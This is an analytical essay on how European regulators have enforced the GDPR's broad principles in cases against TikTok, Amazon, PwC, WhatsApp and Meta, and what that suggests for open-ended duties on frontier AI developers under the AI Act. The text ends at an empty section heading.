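# What the enforcement of GDPR principles shows about open-ended duties on frontier AI developers

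## What is an open-ended duty, and how does the GDPR use one?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the main EU law on the handling of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It has applied since 25 May 2018. It also covers organisations outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The law is built around a short list of principles, including fairness, data minimisation and accountability. These are worded so broadly that each controller must work out for itself what they require. National regulators can fine a controller for breaching them, and the maximum fine for the largest companies is billions of euros.

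The EU has since adopted similar duties for frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. The central duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act of 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The European Commission's AI Office has had powers to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It is not yet clear whether such open-ended duties can constrain these companies, but more than eight years of GDPR enforcement provide some evidence.

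### One duty written two ways

An open-ended duty states a goal or a standard of conduct and leaves the required steps to be worked out case by case. Legal writers usually call such a duty a "standard" or a "principle". A specific rule, by contrast, states in advance exactly what someone must or must not do.

A legislator who wants to limit how long data is stored could write "keep personal data no longer than necessary", which is close to the GDPR's wording, or "delete personal data after 30 days". If a shop films its entrance, the manager can comply with the 30-day rule by setting a timer, and an inspector only has to check the date of the oldest recording. But the shop must then destroy footage of a theft that the police are still investigating on day 30, and it may keep other footage until then even if nobody needed it after day two. Under the first wording, which is an open-ended duty,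 the manager has to decide what the cameras are for, estimate how long that purpose requires the recordings, and probably treat the theft footage separately. The inspector has to judge whether that reasoning holds, and another inspector might judge it differently.

The GDPR contains both open-ended duties and specific rules. Article 8, for example, sets a specific rule that a child's own consent to an online service counts from the age of 16, which a member state may lower to no less than 13. Applying this rule doesn't require judging a child's maturity.

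### Who pays to give a law its content

In the usual economic account, set out in Kaplow (1992), *Rules Versus Standards*, a law is a rule if its content is set before people act and a standard if its content is set afterwards. Kaplow (2012), *General Characteristics of Rules*, treated precision as a separate question. A schedule with forty retention periods for forty types of record is far more detailed than a single 30-day limit, but both are rules because a firm can read them before it acts.

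Who has to work out what good conduct is depends on when the law's content is decided. A lawmaker who writes a rule does this work once, in advance. Under an open-ended duty, every firm has to do it for itself, often by asking lawyers to predict a regulator's view, and the regulator does it again when it decides a case.

Rules tend to be cheaper for common and stable situations, and open-ended duties for rare or fast-changing ones. Let *F* be the cost of working out a rule in advance, *r* the cost of applying it to one case, and *s* the higher cost of resolving one case under an open-ended duty. Over *n* cases the rule costs *F + nr* and the open-ended duty costs *ns*, so the rule is cheaper when *n > F / (s − r)*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs €1 million to prepare, and a case costs €1,000 under the rule and €5,000 under the open-ended duty. The rule then pays for itself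 after 250 cases. If the technology changes after 100 cases and makes the rule useless, the lawmaker has to spend another €1 million on a new rule before the savings have covered the first.

The sum leaves out Kaplow's point, which matters for enforcement, that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule they could read beforehand than a standard that gets its content only after they act. It also treats *s* as fixed, although a regulator can lower it by publishing guidance and reasoned decisions that later firms can follow. An open-ended duty stays expensive for everybody if there is no guidance, but comes close to a rule as guidance accumulates.

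### Principles-based regulation

Besides costs, it also matters that regulators and firms adapt to each other. The main work on this is by the legal scholar Julia Black. Her *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) takes as its leading example the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. The FSA had placed eleven broad Principles for Business at the head of its rulebook. Such principles are general, use qualitative terms, express the reason behind the requirement, and mostly describe behaviour, such as acting with integrity or reasonable care.

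The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop the mis-selling of financial products to the public. It said principles would last longer in a changing market, senior managers and small firms would be able to read them, and firms would have less reason to follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Critics replied that principles make the law unpredictable and allow a regulator to condemn conduct after the event. Some also thought firms would use the latitude to do as little as possible.

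Black thinks both camps can be right, in different parts of the same regime. Black described seven paradoxes of regulation by principle, several of which apply to data protection. Principles give firms room to innovate in how they comply, but a firm that cannot tell what the enforcer will accept may choose the most cautious option. Regulators gain flexibility too, but they may still interpret the principles conservatively, especially when politicians give little support to tough action. Principles also rely on the firm's own compliance department, which gains influence if it is strong but may be overwhelmed if it is weak.

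Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, added the idea of "interpretative risk", the risk that a firm reads a principle in a way that the final arbiter (a regulator, tribunal or court) later rejects. A regulator can reduce such errors by issuing guidance, or soften their consequences by being lenient with firms that took proper care. If it does neither and punishes every minor infraction, Black expects firms to demand clear boundaries and detailed requirements to displace the principles. The timing of guidance is therefore important under the GDPR, because its maximum fines are very large.

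Black's evidence comes mostly from one British regulator with wide enforcement powers and little court involvement, and Black warned against applying it to other regimes without allowing for that. But the finding that a rulebook's wording is a poor guide to how a regulator behaves should apply elsewhere. The FSA's eleven principles came with several thousand pages of detail, and when the financial crisis damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, the FSA renamed its approach "outcomes-focused" but kept all eleven principles.

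### What to expect in a fast-changing field

This theory predicts that a specific rule will give firms certainty and make breaches easy to prove, but that it will become outdated and encourage firms to tick boxes or plan around it. It predicts that an open-ended duty will cover conduct that nobody foresaw. Such a duty also gives the regulator something to enforce when a firm has followed every detailed rule but still defeated the rules' purpose. Black noted that a regulator without a principle to invoke is largely powerless in that situation. The drawbacks of an open-ended duty are uncertainty, costly enforcement and a greater chance that two regulators will disagree. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same trade-off for frontier AI and proposes that regulators begin mainly with principles and move towards rules over time.

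*Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (G'sell, 2025) argued that the GDPR, adopted before generative AI existed, is already ill-suited to it, citing lawful processing, accuracy and erasure. These examples only partly support the view that broad principles age badly, because part of the problem lies in the GDPR's more specific provisions. Erasure is a specific right under Article 17, and the difficulty over lawful processing comes largely from the detailed conditions for valid consent. Accuracy is a better example of how a broad principle can stay in force after people no longer know how to comply with it. The principle plainly still applies to a system that invents facts about people, but nobody can say with confidence what would satisfy it.

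### The principles in Article 5

Article 5 contains the following principles, the first three of which share a single clause:

- Lawfulness: every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Article 6 lists six, among them consent, the performance of a contract, and the controller's legitimate interests where the individual's rights do not override them.
- Fairness: the controller must process data fairly in relation to the "data subject", the person whom the data concern. Article 4 has 26 definitions, and fairness is not among them.
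- Transparency: the controller must be open with data subjects about the processing. Articles 13 and 14 list the information it has to give them.
- Purpose limitation: the controller must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. With safeguards, research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible.
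- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and no more than the purposes require.
- Accuracy: the data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data without delay.
- Storage limitation: the controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require.
- Integrity and confidentiality: the controller must protect the data against unauthorised use, loss and damage, using "appropriate" technical or organisational measures.

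Much of the openness lies in a few words such as "necessary", "reasonable" and "appropriate". Minimisation and storage limitation pose a further difficulty because the limits they set depend on the purpose of the data, which the controller chooses. A company that collects location data "to improve our services" can defend keeping far more data, for far longer, than one that collects it to deliver a parcel. The main check on this is the requirement that purposes be specified, explicit and legitimate, which is itself open to interpretation.

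### Accountability

The last principle, accountability, is in Article 5(2). It makes the controller responsible for complying with the other principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance". A shop that deletes its recordings on time but cannot explain how it chose the retention period may comply with storage limitation and still fall short on accountability.

Other articles add some detail to this. Under Article 24 the controller must take measures to ensure that it complies and can show that it does, scale them to the nature of the processing and the risks to people, and update them where necessary. Under Article 25 it must build safeguards into a system when choosing how the system will work, and the default settings must limit processing to the data needed for each purpose. Under Article 30 it must keep a written record of its purposes, the categories of people and data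 involved, the recipients and, where possible, the planned time limits for erasure, and must give the record to the regulator on request. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from this record-keeping duty unless their processing is more than occasional, involves sensitive data or is likely to put people's rights at risk.

For the planned time limits, for example, the legislator chose not to set a fixed period such as 30 days, so the controller has to set its own, record it and defend it. The regulator can then check whether the period makes sense and whether the controller kept to it. This eases a basic problem of supervision, which is that the firm knows far more about its own systems than any inspector does. Black used the term "meta-regulation" for this approach, in which the regulator examines a firm's internal controls instead of checking each act.

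The weakness of requiring firms to demonstrate compliance is that documents are easier to produce than good conduct. Article 5(2) does not specify how much evidence is enough, so accountability is itself an open-ended duty, and an unsure firm may respond by producing more documents. An understaffed authority may also find it easier to punish a missing record than to test whether a well-documented practice is fair.

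### Authorities, measures and fines

Each member state enforces the GDPR through at least one independent data protection authority, which handles complaints, opens investigations and can demand information or enter a company's premises. When a company processes data across borders, the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment, usually its central administration in the EU, acts as lead authority and is the company's sole point of contact. The lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If the lead authority rejects an objection from one of them, the matter goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which can settle it with a binding decision. The EDPB consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. It also issues guidelines on what the GDPR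 means.

Under Article 58, every authority has the same corrective powers. It can warn a controller that planned processing is likely to break the law, or reprimand it for processing that already has. It can order the controller to comply in a specified way and by a set date. It can restrict or ban the processing, temporarily or permanently, and it can impose a fine in addition to these measures or instead of them. Unlike a fine alone, an order to comply turns a principle into a specific rule for one company. For example, an authority can order a company that must keep data "no longer than necessary" to delete particular records by 1 March.

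Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. The lower is €10 million or, for a business, 2% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The upper is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher. In both tiers, the percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €200 billion faces a maximum of €4 billion in the lower tier and €8 billion in the upper. The actual amount must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the authority must weigh eleven factors, including the infringement's seriousness and duration, whether it was intentional or negligent, and how far the company cooperated.

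The GDPR puts its broadest duties in the upper tier of fines. Breaching Article 5, including its accountability principle, or disobeying an authority's order falls under the 4% ceiling. Failing to keep the records that Article 30 requires falls under the 2% ceiling. Poor security can fall under either, because Article 5 includes security as a principle and Article 32 sets it out in more detail. Neither tier covers the general duty in Article 24 to put compliance measures in place, so an authority that wants to fine a company for lacking them has to rely on another provision, such as the accountability principle.

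## What conduct have regulators found to breach fairness, minimisation and accountability?

To enforce an Article 5 principle, an authority has to apply a word such as "fairly" or "necessary" to a particular screen, database or file. It usually establishes what the company did, decides what the principle requires in that situation, compares the company's conduct with a less intrusive option the company had, and then rules on the breach and the remedy. The comparison often settles the case, because an authority cannot judge whether data are "necessary" without some idea of how the company could manage with less.

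### Fairness: TikTok's pop-ups

In September 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), TikTok's lead authority, fined the company €345 million for how it handled children's data between 31 July and 31 December 2020. At that time TikTok made children's accounts public by default. According to The Irish Times' *TikTok motivates millions of children to skip privacy setting, Irish regulator finds* (2023), the DPC found that TikTok used "vague and opaque" language and failed to tell children that people without a TikTok account could also see their data.

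The fairness finding concerned two pop-ups shown to users aged 13 to 17 (EDPB, 2023). One appeared at registration and invited the child to make the account private. Its right-hand button read "Skip", and a child who pressed it kept a public account, which among other things opened the child's videos to comments. The other appeared when the child was about to post a video, and offered "Post Now" in bold, dark text on the right and a paler "cancel" button. A child who wanted to post privately had to press "cancel" and then look for the privacy settings.

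The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* recounts that the DPC's draft decision of September 2022 proposed finding breaches of the minimisation and security principles and of several more specific articles, but not of fairness. Berlin's authority objected that the pop-ups were "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make, and that they also breached fairness. The two authorities could not agree, so the dispute went to the EDPB.

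The GDPR does not define fairness, so the Board relied on its own guidelines on data protection by design, first published in 2019. These described fair processing as processing that is not unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. In the TikTok case, the Board asked whether the pop-ups presented the options in "an objective and neutral way", and whether the company had made it hard for children to change their settings. The implied comparison was with a screen that gave both choices equal prominence and explained what each would do, which TikTok could presumably have built easily. The Board found that both pop-ups instead nudged children towards the public option and left the consequences unclear. It instructed the DPC to add a breach of fairness and to order TikTok to remove the designs. The final decision gave the company three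 months to comply.

In its announcement, the EDPB based this conclusion on the layout and wording of the screens, and gave no figures for how many children would have chosen a private account if the buttons had looked alike. An authority can therefore find a design unfair without running an experiment or proving harm to a particular child, which makes the principle much easier to enforce. But companies learn only that this amount of steering was too much.

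In the same case, however, the Board could not decide whether TikTok's age checks breached Article 25, under which safeguards must take account of the "state of the art". TikTok barred children under 13, but its age gate was easy to get around, and Italy's authority wanted a finding of breach. The Board had "serious doubts" about whether the checks were effective, and also thought that TikTok's later efforts to find underage users were not systematic enough. But it lacked the information to say what the state of the art had been in late 2020, so it required the DPC only to record the doubts. An authority can easily picture a neutral pop-up, but it needs technical evidence to say what an age check could have achieved in a given year. Without that evidence, it cannot compare the company's measure with what was possible, even when the measure looks weak.

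It is also unclear how much of the €345 million fine was for unfairness. Dale (2023) reported that €165 million related to Articles 5 and 25, and €180 million to a group of breaches beginning with Article 12, which concerns clear communication, so the larger part was for poor information. The €165 million covered the minimisation and security breaches that the DPC had already proposed. One of these concerned "Family Pairing", a feature that let an adult link an account to a child's. The Irish Times reported that it allowed adults to enable direct messages for some teenagers they were not related to. The DPC's summary of the Board's instructions mentions the new fairness finding and a wider order, but no increase in the fine. The finding therefore probably had more effect on the changes TikTok had to make than on the size of the fine.

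### Data minimisation: Amazon's warehouse scanners

The French authority, the CNIL, inspected the offices of Amazon France Logistique and two of its warehouses in November 2019. Workers there carried scanners that logged each item they stored, picked or packed, and the company turned the logs into measures of each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity. In December 2023 the CNIL fined the company €32 million. It objected to three of the indicators:

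- Scanning speed, which Amazon called the "Stow Machine Gun" indicator. It registered an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time", which registered every period of ten minutes or more in which the scanner was inactive.
- "Latency under ten minutes", which registered shorter interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

Amazon relied on its legitimate interest in running the warehouses well as its legal basis. The CNIL accepted that quality and safety were proper aims. It objected to the speed indicator because measuring work to the second was out of proportion to the goal of reducing errors when Amazon already had many other real-time measures. For the two inactivity indicators, it stressed the effect on workers, who might have to justify "every pause or interruption", in words quoted by Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024).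 A worker who stopped for two minutes could expect to be asked why. The CNIL concluded that the workers' interests outweighed the company's, and that Amazon therefore had no legal basis for any of the three indicators.

That part of the decision rested on lawfulness, although the reasoning about excess sounds like minimisation. The CNIL did apply minimisation to the data Amazon kept. According to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over 'intrusive staff surveillance'* (2024), the CNIL considered it excessive to store all the scanner data, and all the statistics derived from it, for every worker. Amazon kept both for 31 days, even for temporary staff. The CNIL examined what data each of the company's stated purposes required. A supervisor helping a struggling worker, or moving someone to a busier station, needs current information and has little use for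 scans from three weeks ago. The CNIL thought weekly figures for each worker would be enough for planning shifts and appraising staff.

Controllers choose their own purposes, and the CNIL found a workable way to deal with this difficulty. It took Amazon's purposes as given and tested how much detail, over how long a period, each one could justify. This method still requires the authority to judge how a warehouse should be run, and a court may disagree.

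On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, partly overturned the CNIL's decision against Amazon. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, it rejected key findings about the monitoring of workers, held that some of the real-time productivity tools were lawful, and cut the fine by more than half, to €15 million. Part of the CNIL's case therefore survived. For almost two years, the CNIL's decision had been the most detailed statement in France of how closely an employer may track a worker's pace. Black's "interpretative risk" is the risk that a firm misreads a principle, but here the regulator misread the law, and employers that followed its decision closely may have given up tools that the law allowed.

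The EU Court of Justice read minimisation more generally in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), a civil claim decided in October 2024 that involved no fine. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had received Facebook advertisements aimed at gay people, although he had not put his sexual orientation on his profile. Meta collected data about users' activity on Facebook and, through cookies and similar tools on other companies' websites, about much of their activity elsewhere. Austria's Supreme Court asked whether minimisation allowed Meta to combine and analyse all of this data for targeted advertising.

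The Court treated minimisation as an expression of proportionality, the general requirement that an interference with a right go no further than its aim justifies. It held that the principle forbids a platform from targeting advertising with all the personal data it has obtained, "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data". Almost any fact about a person might improve an advertisement slightly, so if usefulness were the test, a company could justify unlimited collection by naming advertising as its purpose. The Court rejected that result but set no time limit, leaving the national court to decide how much data and how long a period would be proportionate. A company that keeps browsing data for, say, six months still has to judge for itself whether that is proportionate.

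The Court also considered Schrems's remark about his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The GDPR relaxes its protection of sensitive data that people have manifestly made public, but the Court held that the remark did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation that it had obtained from outside the platform. The Court based that ruling on Article 9, the provision on sensitive data, so even in the leading judgment on minimisation it relied partly on a more detailed rule.

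### Accountability: when missing proof is the breach

The Greek authority's decision 26/2019 against PwC Business Solutions is among the clearest early uses of the accountability principle. The company had asked its employees to consent to the processing of their data. The authority considered consent the wrong basis, since an employee can't easily refuse an employer, and found that the company was processing the data for other reasons, such as performing the employment contract and meeting legal obligations. Employees had a false impression of why the company held their data and what would happen if they withdrew consent.

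On accountability, the authority expected PwC to decide on a legal basis before processing the data, record its reasons, and produce that record when asked. PwC could not produce one. Instead, it had its employees sign a statement that the data it held about them were relevant to their employment. The authority concluded that this shifted the burden of proof onto the employees. It found breaches of lawfulness, fairness and transparency as well as accountability, fined PwC €150,000, and gave it three months to correct its practice.

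Much of the processing, such as paying salaries, could have been lawful if PwC had chosen the right basis, told its staff and written down why. Under the accountability principle, the regulator therefore punished PwC for failing to reason in advance. An authority can establish such a failure without finding out what happened to anybody's data, because it only has to ask for the written reasoning and judge whether it is convincing.

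Six years later the DPC applied much the same reasoning to TikTok, though without relying on the accountability principle, and imposed a far larger fine of €530 million. Staff in China had been able to access European users' data remotely, which counts as a transfer of data to China. The European Commission has never declared China's data protection adequate, so a company that sends data there must meet other conditions, which include appropriate safeguards under Article 46(1) (Data Protection Commission, 2025). TikTok's own assessment of Chinese law had identified features that ruled out treating it as equivalent to EU law.

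Graham Doyle, the DPC's deputy commissioner, said in a statement that TikTok had "failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data enjoyed essentially equivalent protection (*TikTok fined 530m by Irish data protection watchdog*, The Irish Times, 2025). Because TikTok had not made the necessary assessments, it had not addressed the possibility that Chinese authorities would obtain the data under counter-espionage and other laws. As Doyle described it, the breach did not depend on whether the authorities had ever obtained the data. TikTok replied that the DPC had given too little weight to Project Clover, a programme launched in 2023 to store European data in a separate enclave by default. The disagreement was partly about what counts as proof, since a company may build an expensive safeguard and still lack an analysis showing that the safeguard addresses the legal risk.

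Other authorities have punished companies that could not prove compliance, though in smaller ways and again usually under a specific article. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026), part of the law firm's annual survey of GDPR fines, describes several cases in which financial companies could not show that their customers had validly consented. Article 7 expressly requires a controller that relies on consent to be able to prove it. In Britain, which kept a near-identical GDPR after leaving the EU, the Information Commissioner's Office fined Reddit over children's data. GDPRLocal's *Top 5 GDPR Fines in 2026* reports that Reddit had not completed a data protection impact assessment until January 2025. Article 35 requires this written analysis of risks to people before high-risk processing begins. The regulator treated the failure as a separate breach, in addition to breaches of Articles 5, 6 and 8.

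Accountability seems easiest to enforce when another article names the document the company should have. An authority that asks for an impact assessment can see at once whether the company has one. If the authority relies on Article 5(2) alone, it must first establish what record a responsible company would have kept, and the company may argue that nobody had told it to keep one.

### How many fines have authorities imposed for breach of a principle?

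Counts of GDPR fines usually come from the CMS Enforcement Tracker, a public database that sorts each known fine into one of nine types. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2025* (2025) counted 644 fines for "non-compliance with general data processing principles" up to 1 March 2025, averaging €3.8 million, which implies a total of about €2.4 billion. Only "insufficient legal basis for data processing" had more fines, with 669 averaging €2.9 million. Non-compliance with principles was still the second most common type in March 2026, according to CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026).

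Five of the 644 fines make up most of the total. These fines, against Amazon in Luxembourg, Meta (twice), TikTok and Uber, add up to nearly €2.2 billion, while the other 639 average about €0.4 million. A Luxembourg court has since set aside the largest, Amazon's €746 million. Without it, the average fine for breaching principles in the 2025 figures falls to roughly €2.6 million, below the average for legal basis.

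CMS reported in 2026 that fines for breach of principles had by far the highest average, which it attributed partly to the very large fine on TikTok. This is hard to reconcile with its own list of the ten largest fines, which puts TikTok's €530 million fine under insufficient legal basis. Surfshark (2026), a privacy software provider, also put 90% of the value of all fines in 2025 under legal basis, mainly because of four large fines, of which TikTok's was the biggest. Classifying a single fine differently can reverse which of the two types has the higher average, so that ranking is unreliable.

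The classification has other problems. The tracker gives each fine one type, however many breaches it covers, so the whole €345 million fine against TikTok counts as a fine for breach of principles, although more than half was for the transparency group. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *TikTok Limited* entry also omits Article 5(1)(a), the fairness principle, from its list of articles, even though its summary mentions dark patterns. Someone searching for fairness fines by article could miss the best-known one. The tracker may also classify similar conduct under different types. Uber's €290 million fine for sending drivers' data to the United States counts under principles, while Meta's and TikTok's fines for sending data abroad count under legal basis.

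Fines that cite the same article can be listed under different types in the tracker. The compliance vendor Captain Compliance reproduces part of the tracker, including two Spanish fines on banks from early 2025 that cite only Article 5(1)(f), the security principle. One is listed under security measures and the other under principles. The table compares these two fines with three of the cases above.

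| Company and fine | Principles breached | More specific articles breached | Type in the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, €345 million (2023) | Fairness, minimisation, security | 12, 13, 24, 25 | General principles |
| Amazon France Logistique, €32 million (2023), cut to €15 million | Minimisation | 6, 12, 13, 32 | General principles |
| TikTok, €530 million (2025) | None | 13, 46 | Legal basis |
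| Orange Bank, €200,000 (2025) | Security | None | Security measures |
| Caja Rural de Asturias, €12,000 (2025) | Security | None | General principles |

Counting fines by article instead of by type would not help much, because the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *GDPR Fines* statistics combine all the principles under "Art. 5" without separating, say, accountability from accuracy. The database also covers only published fines, and publication practices vary by country. CMS acknowledges in *Methodology & Contacts* (2026) that the data are "inevitably incomplete". The figure of 644 is best read as the number of published fines in which someone at CMS judged a principle to be the main issue.

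### Do authorities enforce principles alone?

In the large cases, regulators almost never rely on a principle alone. The decisions against TikTok in 2023 and Amazon France Logistique each combined at least one principle with four or more specific articles, and the Reddit fine followed the same pattern. PwC comes closest to an exception, because the Greek authority built its case mainly on Article 5, but it too had to use Article 6 to decide which legal basis was correct. The Spanish bank fines do rest on a single principle, but they are small, and that principle is security, which has the closest equivalent elsewhere in the GDPR, in Article 32. They are therefore weak evidence of whether an authority could punish unfairness alone.

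The pairing is partly a result of how the law is structured. CMS calls Article 5 a "catch-all provision" whose principles cover everything that the other articles set out in more detail, so an authority that has proved a specific breach can often add a principle with little extra work. It also has an incentive to do so, because adding the principle raises the maximum fine from 2% to 4% of turnover when the specific breach is of Article 25 or 32. If a court later rejects the authority's interpretation of a broad term, the specific findings may still support part of the fine.

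This pairing applies to whole decisions, but within a decision a principle may be the only ground for objecting to a particular practice. No article of the GDPR mentions the colour or position of buttons, but the EDPB could still object to TikTok's pop-ups under the fairness principle. No article sets how long an employer may keep scanner data either, so the CNIL had to rely on minimisation to object to the 31 days. In both cases the principle covered conduct that no legislator had described, as the theory of open-ended duties predicts. Applying it also produced something close to a specific rule for other companies to follow, such as not making the private option harder to find than the public one.

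The GDPR is therefore better evidence for broad principles backed by detailed articles than for broad principles alone. Breaches of the detailed articles were simpler to prove, and those articles often gave authorities the documents they needed to prove the other breaches. A regulator with only an open-ended duty to enforce would have to win every case by comparing what the company did with what it could have done. The EDPB couldn't make that comparison for TikTok's age checks, a fairly simple technology, nearly three years after the events.

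## Do different regulators read the same principle the same way?

The Irish and Berlin authorities looked at the same TikTok pop-ups, and only the Berlin authority called them unfair. Such differences usually stay hidden because only one authority handles a case confined to its country. In cross-border cases, the GDPR lets authorities object to each other's draft decisions. When they cannot agree, the EDPB publishes a decision that records who objected to what. These decisions provide detailed evidence of how far regulators differ, but they leave out cases the authorities settled among themselves.

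### How a cross-border case proceeds

Anyone can complain to their own national authority, which passes a cross-border complaint to the lead authority. An Austrian Facebook user complained on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The Austrian authority referred the complaint to the Irish authority five days later (Data Protection Commission, 2022). The Irish authority opened an inquiry that August and decided the case on 31 December 2022, more than four and a half years after the complaint.

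A lead authority can also open an inquiry itself, as the DPC did into WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook (now Meta). The European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021) gives the dates of each step:

1. Inquiry. The DPC began on 10 December 2018, after a number of complaints and a request from Germany's federal authority. An investigator heard WhatsApp's comments and finished a report in September 2019.
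2. Draft decision. A separate decision-maker sent WhatsApp preliminary findings in May 2020 and proposed penalties in August. The DPC sent its draft decision to the other authorities on 24 December 2020.
3. Objections. The other authorities have four weeks to object. An objection counts only if it is "relevant and reasoned", which means that it must explain what is wrong with the draft and what risk this poses to people's rights. Eight authorities objected, from France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and (twice) Germany, where the states have their own authorities.
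4. Attempted compromise. The DPC replied in April 2021 and suggested compromises. Italy withdrew one objection, but no proposal satisfied everyone, and on 3 June the DPC referred the dispute to the EDPB.
5. Binding decision. The Board needs a two-thirds majority within one month, or two in a complex case. If it misses that deadline, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks. It decided on 28 July 2021.
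6. Final decision. The lead authority then has a month to issue its own decision in line with the Board's. The European Data Protection Board published its ruling on 2 September, by which time the DPC had fined WhatsApp €225 million.

A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act alone, as Italy's did when it temporarily banned OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023.

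### The WhatsApp dispute

The WhatsApp inquiry examined whether the company was transparent with its users and with people who had no account but whose phone numbers it obtained from users' address books. The DPC found that WhatsApp had given users 59% of the information the law required and had given non-users none. In its draft decision, the DPC found breaches of Articles 12, 13 and 14, which set out what a controller must tell people and how.

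Italy argued that failures on this scale also breached the transparency principle in Article 5. The Board agreed, citing the "gravity and the overarching nature and impact of the infringements". On this view, a company that breaks the detailed articles also breaks the principle behind them only if the failures are serious enough, but the Board did not say how serious they must be.

Hungary wanted the DPC to add a finding that data minimisation had been breached. The Board accepted that the objection was properly reasoned, but found too little evidence in the file to decide it because the DPC had investigated only transparency. The lead authority's choice of what to investigate therefore largely determines which principles other authorities can test, and a disagreement about minimisation may never be resolved.

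Much of the rest of the dispute was about how to calculate a fine. The DPC had proposed between €30 million and €50 million. Germany's federal authority called this "hardly noticeable for the undertaking" and worked out that it came to at most 11 cents for each person affected. The European Data Protection Board had to settle several questions of method:

- Several breaches at once. Article 83(3) limits the total fine for linked processing to "the amount specified for the gravest infringement". The DPC set an amount for each breach and then imposed only the one for the gravest. If three breaches merited €10 million, €20 million and €30 million, WhatsApp would pay €30 million. France, Portugal and Germany thought the article referred to the legal maximum, so that all the breaches should count up to that ceiling. The Board agreed with them.
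- Turnover. The DPC used turnover only to calculate the maximum fine. The Board held that it could also affect the amount, since a fine that deters a small firm may not deter a very large one.
- Intention. Hungary and Italy thought WhatsApp had acted deliberately. The Board agreed with the DPC that the evidence showed only negligence.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) pointed out in its defence that the EDPB had no agreed position on Article 83(3) and that other authorities had applied it very differently in earlier cases. The EDPB instructed the DPC to impose a higher fine but named no figure. The DPC chose €225 million, according to its own summary, *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*.

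### The Meta dispute

The complaints against Facebook and Instagram, which the DPC decided together at the end of 2022, produced a clearer disagreement about what the law meant. Just before the GDPR applied, Meta switched the legal basis for most of its processing from users' consent to its contract with them. Users had to accept new terms of service or lose access. Article 6 allows processing that is "necessary" to perform a contract, and Meta argued that this included advertising based on users' behaviour.

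In its decision, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) called the essential facts "simple and not in dispute", so the authorities disagreed only about what the law meant. The DPC thought Meta could in principle rely on the contract, because Facebook and Instagram were personalised services and personalised advertising was central to the bargain with users. Ten of the 47 authorities involved objected that the core of the contract was much narrower and did not need such advertising, according to the DPC's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

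The Board sided with the objectors. Under the DPC's reading, a company that writes the contract can make almost any use of data "necessary" to it, a weakness already seen with minimisation. The objectors' reading requires a regulator to decide what a social network essentially is, regardless of its terms.

The Board also added a breach of fairness to the DPC's findings. Everyone agreed that Meta had not told users clearly which legal basis it relied on for which processing, and the DPC treated this as a failure of transparency. The European Data Protection Board's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023) found it unfair as well, because the lack of clarity affected what users could reasonably expect, Meta had presented its services misleadingly, and the relationship between Meta and its users was unbalanced. Unfairness in the TikTok case lay in the design of two screens, whereas in the Meta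 case it lay in a serious failure to inform users by a company much more powerful than they were. That description probably fits many breaches of transparency by large platforms.

The table compares the Irish drafts with the final decisions. The lower end of the Facebook range comes from The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission increases Meta fines to €390m after European ruling* (2023).

| Service and year | Breaches the Board added | Fine in the draft | Final fine | Final fine as a multiple of the highest draft figure |
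|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | Transparency principle; two parts of Article 13; a wider breach of Article 14 | €30–50 million | €225 million | 4.5 |
| Facebook, 2022 | Fairness; lack of a legal basis (Article 6) | €28–36 million | €210 million | 5.8 |
| Instagram, 2022 | Fairness; lack of a legal basis (Article 6) | Up to €23 million | €180 million | 7.8 |

These multiples exaggerate the disagreement over principles. In the Meta cases, the Board ordered a fine for the missing legal basis and "significantly higher" fines for transparency breaches that the DPC had already found. It asked only for "appropriate corrective measures" for unfairness. Much of the WhatsApp increase was due to the questions about turnover and multiple breaches, which would have arisen whatever duty WhatsApp had broken.

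Authorities' disputes over a specific article can also go to the European Data Protection Board. Facebook's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 followed another binding decision, according to the Board's list of fines. The case concerned data transfers to the United States, and the Data Protection Commission (2023) based its finding on Article 46(1), which contains no Article 5 principle.

Regulators also often agree. In a further case against WhatsApp, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) proposed no new fine for poor transparency because it had already fined the company €225 million for the same period. The DPC (2023) reported that all 47 authorities accepted this.

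### A common method for calculating fines

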